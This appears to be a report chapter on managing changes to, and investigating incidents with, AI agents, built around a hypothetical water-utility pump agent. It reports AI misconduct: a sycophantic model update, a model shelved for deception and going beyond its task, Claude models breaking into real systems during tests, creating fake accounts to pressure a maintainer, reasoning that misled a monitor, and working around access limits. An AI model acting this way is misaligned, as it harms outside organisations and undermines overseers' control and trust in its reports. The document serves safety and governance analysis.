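The company had also changed its staffing without a review. Its mechanical engineer had left early that year, and an electrical engineer was coordinating the department, a role for which the inquiry considered that engineer unqualified. A senior engineer at one of the plant's owners had agreed to help, but nobody asked for that help. One maintenance engineer reportedly had doubts about restarting without knowing why the reactor had cracked, but there is no record that anyone acted on them.

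### What the US rule requires

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) made management of change compulsory at plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Its steps suit many kinds of change, though the rule would not apply to a British company's water pumps.

The relevant paragraph is 29 CFR 1910.119(l). Its current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities. Before any change, the employer must address:

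- the technical basis for it;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any changes to operating procedures;
- the time period it needs;
- who must authorise it.

The employer must then inform and train the affected staff, including contractors, before restarting that part of the process, and must update the safety information and operating procedures. Under the first item, someone at Flixborough would have had to explain why a bent pipe on scaffolding could withstand the pressure.

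The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". A fitter can swap a worn valve for another that meets the same specification without a review, but a valve made of a different metal needs a review.

Under guidance attached to the rule, changes include revisions to computer programs and alarms. Operators may adjust a process within its established limits but need approval to go outside them. A checklist may be enough to review a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a hazard analysis and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

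Temporary changes need a review too. The guidance says they have caused several catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone controls them. It recommends setting a time limit and using the same procedure to confirm that staff have put everything back.

### Six changes to an agent

An agent can change in more ways than a valve can, and some of these changes look like office administration. The table lists a suggested review for each kind of change.

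| What changes | Example at the water company | Review before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model | Full review: repeat the tests, run the old and new models on the same recorded days, reset the alarms, restart the trial and ask the director for approval |
| Prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | A manager adds "save more energy at night" | Rerun a fixed set of simulated nights, closures and sensor faults; full review if the edit alters a goal or limit |
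| Tool | The agent gains remote control of valves on the mains | New hazard analysis of the tool together with all the existing ones |
| Permission | A manager widens the pump range for a dry summer | Check against known dangerous combinations; set an expiry date |
| Data source | A new weather service supplies the demand forecast | Test with missing, frozen and wrong data; check which safeguards use the same source |
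| Supervisor's workload | One engineer starts covering two control rooms | Recalculate the review load and retest response times on the busiest shift |

The change in the last row is the easiest to overlook because nobody has touched the agent. Flixborough suggests that changes in staffing also need to be managed, and the US regulator takes the same view. Under a 2009 OSHA memorandum cited by the law firm Fisher Phillips, reorganisations, staffing changes and budget revisions can require management of change. If the company's safety case assumes that one engineer covers one control room, it is no longer valid when that engineer has to cover two.

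The reviews in the table will not happen if nobody notices the change. Software can check the model's version number every hour, but a supplier may alter hidden instructions or filters without changing that number. The company could therefore run the same 50 simulated situations every night and investigate if the agent's choices vary more than usual.

An emergency stop can have its review the next morning, but giving the agent wider powers should always wait for one.

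### Is a supplier's update a replacement in kind?

A new pump can be a replacement in kind because engineers know which of its properties matter, such as flow, pressure and materials. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a language model, because the effects of changing one are too hard to predict. A new model that matches or beats the old one on a supplier's list of tests may still differ in ways the tests don't measure. The Flixborough pipe failed even though it matched every measurement that anyone had thought to take.

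The nearest equivalent is moving an identical model file to new servers without changing the surrounding software or settings. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, can confirm that the file is the same. Companies that use a model over the internet usually cannot inspect the file, so they depend on the supplier's commitment to a fixed version. Anything else a supplier calls an update, including a faster or cheaper model under the same name, needs a review.

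That review can be lighter if the safety case relies mainly on separate checking software that has not changed, but it still has to cover any alarms tuned to the old model.

A change can pass the supplier's own review and still be bad. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such change, an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version was too agreeable. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

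The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, much as Nypro's managers restarted the plant despite one engineer's doubts.

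OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. It had expected the update's effect to be subtle, so it had not announced the update proactively. A business customer waiting for an announcement would have had no reason to review anything.

OpenAI also took time to withdraw the new version. It monitored the version for two days, edited its instructions on the Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on the Monday, which took about 24 hours. On that timetable, the pump agent would have made about 800 changes between the release of a faulty model and its complete removal. The water company should ask its supplier to keep the previous version available and practise switching back to it.

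### Two decisions by developers in 2026

In its 2025 account, OpenAI said it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, and promised to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond its task without checking back for directions.

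*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model OpenAI gave up was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. For a company deploying agents, that improvement would have made the faults worse, since people check an agent less often when it works well alone. The decision is good evidence that a developer can refuse a change shortly before launch. It is weaker evidence about the standard OpenAI applied, because OpenAI both set that standard and judged whether the model met it.

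Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

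Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. It mainly wanted time to secure its models' weights (the files that hold what a model has learned) and to improve the new model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

The 14-day wait treats a new model as a change to the developer's own operation. A review only before public release is too late if the model has already been writing the company's code. But the value of the wait depends on the checks that people carry out during it. If the water company let a new model recommend settings for 14 days, it would collect 2,800 recommendations. Even if none was hazardous, the safety case's calculation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of hazardous recommendations was below about one in 930. The wait also covers only research on capabilities,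 so other internal uses could start sooner.

Both companies made these decisions voluntarily and could reverse them. A US chemical plant that skipped its review would break the law. Amodei proposes legislation that would put some comparable duties on AI developers.

### Two safe tools that are unsafe together

The table asks for a new tool to be analysed with all the existing ones because separate approvals can each be correct and still permit a dangerous combination. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this formally. The proof needs only two capabilities and one forbidden outcome. At the water company they might be:

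- *u₁*: slow the pump that feeds the hilltop district;
- *u₂*: close the district's other main by remote control;
- *f*: pressure too low to keep dirty water out.

One rule connects them: *u₁* and *u₂* together produce *f*, and neither does so alone. Write cl(*A*) for everything that can result from a set of capabilities *A*. Then:

cl({*u₁*}) = {*u₁*}

cl({*u₂*}) = {*u₂*}

cl({*u₁*, *u₂*}) = {*u₁*, *u₂*, *f*}

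Engineers will find that the pressure holds when they test the pump tool with both mains open, or the valve tool with the pump at full speed. Both teams are right to approve their tool, but an agent with both tools can make people ill. So can two agents with one tool each, for example if a contractor's scheduling agent can close the main.

Spera accepts that the phenomenon is not new to mathematicians or security specialists, but applies it to agents and works out what checking is possible. Ten tools can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. Finding all the smallest dangerous combinations is computationally hard in general, but checking one proposed combination against a list of known rules is quick. The water company could take the dangerous combinations from its hazard analysis and have software check every new permission against them, across all the agents that affect the network.

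Such combinations are common. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This figure does not measure how many combinations were dangerous. Spera also has a commercial interest, since a provisional patent covers the methods.

The check has two weaknesses for a water company. It can find only the dangers somebody has written down as rules. It also assumes that removing a capability from a safe set always leaves a safe set, which is false for pumps. An agent that can slow a pump but has lost permission to speed it up may leave a district's supply at its night setting through the morning peak. Withdrawing a single permission therefore needs a review, unless the conventional controller takes over that task at the same time.

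### Amazon's outages

When the agent makes a change, the first question is whether management of change applies. Under the US guidance, setting a new pump speed within the permitted range would count as ordinary operation, but a request to go outside that range would count as a change. Ordering an identical bearing is a replacement in kind, which is also exempt, but ordering a different type of pump is a change. These exemptions cover much less of a coding agent's work, because the guidance treats revisions to computer programs as changes.

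Amazon's recent outages involved software changes of this kind, though the accounts of them conflict. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* summarises the news reports. The Financial Times linked Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to outages at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. One of these lasted 13 hours in December 2025, after Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated part of its environment. Business Insider obtained an internal document that tied a separate outage of Amazon's online store to the company's coding assistant, Q.

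In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one that lasted six hours and stopped customers from paying or reaching their accounts. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes an internal briefing that linked AI-assisted changes to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning wide effects. The briefing listed new uses of AI without established safeguards as one cause. Junior and mid-level engineers would reportedly need a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted code change.

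Amazon disputes much of this. It blamed people for the cloud outages, and said that only one of the retail incidents involved AI tools directly. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". A spokesperson also disputed the reported sign-off rule. CNBC reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes disappeared from a memo before the engineers met to discuss the outages. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many outages AI contributed to, or whether the rule exists in the form reported.

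Even on Amazon's account, one of the agent's data sources, a wiki, had become out of date, and nobody had managed that change. A sign-off rule might not have helped, because a senior engineer who trusted the same wiki could have approved the same mistake. The reported rule also depends on people declaring that AI helped them. Basing the review on how much damage a change could do would avoid this problem and also catch dangerous changes made by people.

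The outages also provide little evidence that AI-assisted changes fail more often than others. If AI helps with 80% of changes and these fail at the same rate as the rest, 80% of failures will involve AI. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted by Tech Brew, argues that AI code should be judged against the human error rate. That comparison is fair for a single change, but it ignores the number of changes. If AI triples that number and the error rate stays the same, the company will have three times as many failures.

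### Twenty hours of review a day

Suppose the water company required an engineer to spend six minutes approving each of the agent's 200 daily changes. This would take 20 hours a day, or two and a half eight-hour shifts without breaks. The company has only one engineer on duty, who also has to deal with alarms and burst pipes.

The problem is worse at busy times than the average suggests. If the agent requests 30 changes in the hour before breakfast and one engineer can deal with ten of them, 20 will be left at the end of the hour. The last of these will wait about two more hours, even if no further requests arrive. Some of the requests will be to speed up pumps for the morning peak, so delaying them could cause the low pressure that the review is meant to prevent.

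In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) expect this mismatch throughout software development, because a company can add agents much faster than it can add people who are able to judge their work. Unreviewed changes then pile up. One control they list is "verification backpressure", which slows agents down when reviewers fall behind. This is sensible for software that can ship next week, but the water company has to meet morning demand even when reviewers are behind.

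The company can instead review a class of changes once and have software check that each later change belongs to it. The danger depends on the state of the network, so a suitable class might be "reduce a pump's speed by up to 5% while every other main into the district is open and the pressure readings are fresh". The approval should lapse when the model or a relevant data source changes, because the reviewers assessed the old arrangement.

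Engineers can test whether the classes work by sampling unreported changes. In the earlier table of authority, 160 of the 200 daily changes needed no report. Suppose engineers examine a random 16 of these each day, which takes 96 minutes. If a fault affects 5% of the changes, they have a 56% chance of seeing it on the first day and a 98% chance within five days. Sampling is less reliable for rare faults. If one change in 10,000 is hazardous, the 160 unreported changes a day will include about six hazardous ones a year. The engineers can expect to sample one about every 20 months, and it may have done its harm before they see it.

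With automatic rollback, software restores the previous setting when a measurement crosses a limit, such as pressure falling too low. It can act within seconds and doesn't need an engineer for each change. But it depends on the measurement, so it would not have worked with the stuck sensor in the hilltop case. It also works only if the old setting is still safe. If a crew has closed a main since the agent's last change, the previous pump speed may be wrong as well. The agent might also repeat the change, so the software should block further attempts until an engineer has looked at the problem.

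These methods compensate for some of one another's weaknesses. Pre-approved classes remove most of the routine work, sampling can reveal a badly defined class, and rollback limits some of the damage until then. Reports and approval requests take the duty engineer 100 minutes a day. Sampling adds 96 minutes, bringing the total to about three and a quarter hours, but someone else can do the sampling.

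### Who accepts the remaining risk

Any of these arrangements will let some hazardous changes through, so somebody has to accept the residual risk. Wang and Liu separate the authority to accept that risk from the work of preparing a change, so an agent can produce a change and the evidence for it without gaining that authority.

The number of signatures on a form does not show who makes the final decision, because five people may approve a change while one manager can overrule them all. Wang and Liu call this a single-centre organisation. In a multi-anchor organisation, independent parties must each accept the change. For example, a safety department may be able to refuse a change, and normally nobody can waive its refusal.

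Their example is an online shop that marks an order "cancelled" both when the customer cancels it and when the payment times out. Agents can quickly add a separate "expired" status throughout the software, but someone still has to decide what happens if a payment arrives after the order has expired. The people responsible for orders and those responsible for payments both have to accept that decision. Wang and Liu present this as an untested theory, but it is useful for examining a sign-off rule. A senior engineer has real authority if they have time to study a change and can refuse it without being overruled, but one who signs 50 changes a day to keep releases moving is more likely to become a moral crumple zone.

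At the water company, the accountable director could accept the risk of running a particular version of the agent within its operating envelope. The head of water quality would have to agree separately to any change that might let dirty water into the pipes. The duty engineer would approve individual requests within the risk that the director and the head of water quality had accepted. Each acceptance should name the person who gave it, describe the risk, set an expiry date and list the changes that would cancel it.

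Whoever accepts the risk also has to consider the total across all sites. On the safety case's figures, a hazardous change gets past the checking software about once every 14 years. If the company installs the same agent at nine more sites of the same size, it should expect one about every 16 months across the ten sites. Each installation may look like a replacement in kind, since the model, prompt and tools are identical. Ten site managers could each reasonably accept one event in 14 years without anyone having accepted the combined risk.

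## How should incidents involving AI agents be investigated?

Sooner or later, a hazardous change will get past the water company's checking software. People will then ask who should answer for it and how to prevent a repeat. A safety investigation deals only with prevention. The international rules for civil aviation, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, make prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and exclude assigning blame or liability.

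This separation encourages witnesses to speak openly. An engineer who expects an interview to lead to prosecution will say as little as possible, and the investigators will lose the best account of conditions in the control room during the incident.

### Why investigators distrust "human error"

In the Second World War, pilots of the American B-17 bomber sometimes raised the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the wing flaps. Calling this "pilot error" was accurate but did nothing to prevent it from happening again. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two switches looked alike and sat side by side. Attaching a small wheel to the wheel switch and a flap shape to the flap switch made them hard to confuse.

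Safety researchers such as Sidney Dekker think investigators should explain why a person made an error instead of using the error to explain the incident. An inquiry that stops at one person's mistake leaves the same conditions in place for the next person. Hindsight makes errors harder to explain. For example, an investigator may know which of 40 readings mattered, when the engineer at the time did not.

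Aviation investigators use a checklist, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, to keep looking for further causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe its four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. In the hilltop case, the unsafe act was the engineer's late correction of the pump speed. The burst pipe across town was a precondition, the plan to run nights with one engineer fell under supervision, and a tight staffing budget might be the organisational influence.

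Investigators also need people to report mistakes. In a just culture, an employer does not punish staff for honest mistakes that are in keeping with their training and experience, but still holds them to account for gross negligence and deliberate harm. EU aviation law defines the term similarly. To tell the cases apart, the psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. Most engineers handling two emergencies at once would have been late, so punishing this one would achieve nothing. Few would have muted the alarm to sleep, so an engineer who did that could be held to account.

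The test's fairness depends on who applies it. For example, a manager who cut the night shift should not decide whether the night engineer was negligent.

### Is "model error" a better stopping point?

"Model error" has the same weakness as "human error" as an explanation. If the water company concluded that its agent chose a bad pump speed, it might wait for a better model and leave the stuck sensor and the unreported closure unaddressed. After the PocketOS deletion, a finding that the agent guessed wrongly would not have removed the powerful token from where the agent found it. A model's behaviour also depends on people's decisions, including how to train it and when to release it.

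Investigators can also make the opposite mistake of blaming only the equipment around an agent. They may then miss behaviour by the agent that will cause trouble elsewhere. Anthropic published two accounts of the same incidents in 2026, and the first leaned towards blaming the equipment.

### Anthropic's July account

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found that a Claude model had broken into real systems in six of them. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

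In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information by breaking into a practice network. Anthropic had switched off its usual misuse filters to measure what the models could do. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. In one incident, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

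The earliest incidents dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, found all three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the organisations three days after that. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It thought the models had arguably been reasonable to believe that the systems they encountered were simulated. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but cautioned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison. In keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", Anthropic planned the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

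The word used for an incident can imply a cause before anyone has established one. Axios added a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* explaining that the models did not "escape", because the connection had been open all along.

### The September reassessment

In September, Anthropic still described the misconfiguration as the immediate cause, but added that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, continuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because its only evidence was the models' own statements.

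The clearest evidence of bias concerns Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful software. Investigators showed each piece of information the model had received during the incident, by itself, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of these items to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise these signs, but did so far less often during the task.

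Investigators also edited the record of the incident and reran it from chosen points. At one of these points, strengthening the evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model continued with actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, regardless of how strong the evidence was. When a message stated outright that the target was a live public system, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

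The reassessment also weakened July's encouraging comparison. The newest model did behave well, but that may have been luck. When investigators reran it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions had carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if whatever kept it going through one set of ten actions also kept it going through the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

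While collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search, in July, had missed. They included a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

### What replaces the witness interview

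An AI model usually keeps no memory of a run except what is in the record, so interviewing it differs from interviewing the engineer on duty, who may be mistaken or dishonest but remembers the incident. To "interview" a model, investigators give it part of the record and a question, and it generates new text. The answer may be informative, but it is closer to an interpretation of the record than to a recollection.

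An agent's answers about its actions can depend on how investigators ask. At one set of points in the Mythos 5 record, Anthropic found that the model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question included a promise that operators would not read the reply. When the model admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its activity only 7% of the time.

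This problem has also appeared outside Anthropic's investigation. In replications of the incident at AISI, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

A model's reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When investigators removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Human investigators could reduce the same risk by reading the action logs before the model's reasoning.

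Rerunning an edited record avoids this problem. If the agent slowed the hilltop pump in 150 of 200 runs when the frozen pressure reading was unmarked, but in only five of 200 when it was marked as stale, the missing warning would be a cause the company could fix.

The method also has weaknesses. An edited record may not reproduce the original situation, and a model that has already misbehaved in the unedited part may continue to do so. Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. Such tools can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic called the results inconclusive on their own. It still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most experience of interpreting them. Relying on them seems reasonable for forming hypotheses, but given the July account, they are a weak basis for a finding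 about what a model believed.

### Corrective actions

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, describes changes to equipment, staffing and training.

In response to the incidents, Anthropic moved high-risk cybersecurity tests into stronger isolation and installed software that detects unexpected internet connections and attempts to get out of a test environment. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check the isolation before every test and confirm that the exercise can be solved. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet may be false.

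Most of the staffing changes came before the disclosure and were not a response to the July findings. In an effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. The company admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

Anthropic had also begun changing its training in the spring. It froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, such as tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. It suspects that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the incidents. It has since expanded training on impossible tasks, in which the model earns a reward only for stopping.

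The September reassessment identified a management decision that an inquiry would have missed if it had stopped at "model error". Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises of this kind. It released the version without them, partly because employees found that version more usable and partly because the company suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. Its tests had shown only a small difference in alignment between the two. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

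It is still unclear how well the changes work. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

### Comparing the two explanations

The July and September explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environment had been sealed, so the misconfiguration was a cause. But the misconfiguration does not explain why the models continued after encountering evidence that their targets were real.

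The AISI incident helps to separate the two causes, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidentally open connection cannot explain what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted harmful code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

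The better explanation depends on what an organisation wants to prevent. A test laboratory can seal its environment, and should do that first because it works regardless of the model. The water company cannot seal off its agent, which has to reach real pumps to be useful, so September's findings about behaviour matter more to the company. Anthropic thinks such severe behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, but it has found milder versions outside hacking tests.

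In one of September's experiments, investigators reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An instruction given at the start of a long shift may therefore have little effect by the end. The water company could repeat the limits before each command, though only separate software can enforce them.

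### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases on real websites, including sites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, accessed restricted data, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its web access. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

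In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to detectives. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

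A delay like this includes the time the developer takes to notice what its model did and the time it then takes to tell the people affected. Better monitoring shortens the first, while the second depends on who has the authority to decide to tell them. A company should record the two separately, because a single figure of 81 days does not show which one to fix.

Detection is harder when an agent uses a tool as the tool's designers intended. A monitor that looks for break-ins would not normally flag a correctly completed web form. Similarly, the pump agent could raise a well-formed maintenance order for a fault that does not exist, and the company would discover this only by comparing orders with what crews find on site.

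Anthropic says most of the October cases involved "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. The pattern resembles the recklessness Anthropic described in September, though the company considers the October cases significantly less severe. Anthropic is modifying Claude's training to reduce this behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

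### What to preserve

Investigators could do the work described above only because Anthropic had kept the records and still had the models. A water company that buys its agent may have neither. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep three kinds of material for investigators: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The table lists this material for the pump agent and adds records of supervision.

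| Evidence | What the water company should keep | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and settings, and a contractual right to rerun it | Whether the agent makes the same choice again, and how often |
| Prompts | Standing instructions, the day's task, and any notes the agent carried forward | Whether it had been told about the limit it crossed |
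| Tool calls | Every command with its time, and the data that came back | What the agent did and what information it had |
| Written reasoning | The full text, stored separately from the action log | Possible explanations to test |
| Permissions | The credentials it held and any others it could reach | Why nothing blocked the command |
| Environment | Raw sensor data, valve positions, closures and software versions | What was true at the time, whatever the agent believed |
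| Supervision | Alerts, responses and the engineer's other work that shift | Whether anyone could have stepped in |

Stopping the agent is urgent but can destroy evidence, for example if closing the session erases the agent's notes. The stop procedure should therefore automatically save a copy of the evidence, and nobody should restart the agent or accept an update until someone has checked that the copy is complete.

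The company also has to keep records long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. Anthropic found its January incident in August, more than six months later. A deployer that kept its logs for only the EU AI Act's six-month minimum might already have deleted them. Storage is a weak reason to delete records this early. If each of the agent's 200 daily changes produced 100 kilobytes of records, a year of records would take up about 7.3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy is a better reason to limit how long records are kept, and Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that investigators' needs have to be balanced against it.

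### Sorting the causes

Ezell and colleagues also propose a way to analyse such evidence, because public incident databases usually lack the sensitive details that reveal causes. They look for three kinds of factor. System factors come from how people built and trained the agent, including its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

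In the hilltop case, a system factor was that the integrator's software did not flag frozen readings. The contextual factors were the stuck sensor and the missing notice of the closed main. The agent's cognitive error was treating an unchanging reading as healthy. Cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors, so an investigator who finds one should keep asking what led to it. The categories can overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise using whichever points to a useful fix.

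The proposal gives investigators hypotheses to test, but it has no established record of preventing incidents. It also focuses on the agent, so an investigator who used nothing else might overlook that only one engineer was working the night shift. The water company could add the supervision and organisational levels from the aviation checklist.

### Who has to be told

California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The table compares both laws with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme that NASA has run for the US aviation regulator since 1976.

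| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the most advanced models | Such developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, voluntarily |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | None, but reporting within ten days can protect the reporter from a penalty |
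| Near misses | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded | Included; they are a main purpose of the scheme |

The California and New York laws cover only "critical safety incidents". In California, these include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, or after a developer loses control of a model. The only category that requires no actual harm is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's definition closely follows California's.

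Under this wording, the Anthropic incidents of 2026 would probably not have required a report. They injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins. The false police tip is even further from the threshold. Both deadlines also start only once the developer knows about an incident, so New York's 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the months in which nobody noticed. Neither law covers a water company that only uses an agent. British safety law requires employers to report some "dangerous occurrences" that hurt nobody, but the list mostly concerns equipment such as cranes and pressure vessels.

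A crash in December 1974 taught aviation the value of reporting near misses. A TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. Under the scheme that followed, NASA removes names from reports before sharing them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots have reported, though not for crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens, but a single good report can still reveal a hazard.

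AI companies mostly share such warnings voluntarily. Anthropic began its July review because OpenAI had published an incident of its own, and might otherwise have found nothing for months longer. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two cases in which outside attackers targeted METR's systems. METR believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information, but it treated the cases as near misses and spent more on security. A confidential reporting scheme could help companies that fear bad publicity to share warnings, as long as it did not replace prompt notice to the people affected.

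The water company can begin with its own records. According to the safety case's figures, the checking software stops about seven hazardous changes a year at one site. Fear of punishment gives an agent no reason to hide these changes, and the software can log them without the agent's help. Engineers and repair crews need protection from punishment, because they are the ones who can report that somebody forgot to log a closure.

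## What can be learned from cars, aircraft and medical software?

No British law deals specifically with AI agents that run pumps, so the water company has to work out most of its own rules. Other industries already have rules for machines that make safety-relevant decisions. These rules set out who holds the legal duty, what they must show, which changes need new approval and who monitors the machine in use. Driverless cars are the closest comparison with the pump agent, because in both cases no person chooses the individual actions.

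### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the government to authorise a vehicle that passes a self-driving test. To pass, the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road ready to step in. The test applies to particular locations and circumstances, so the same car could pass for motorways in daylight but fail for city streets in snow.

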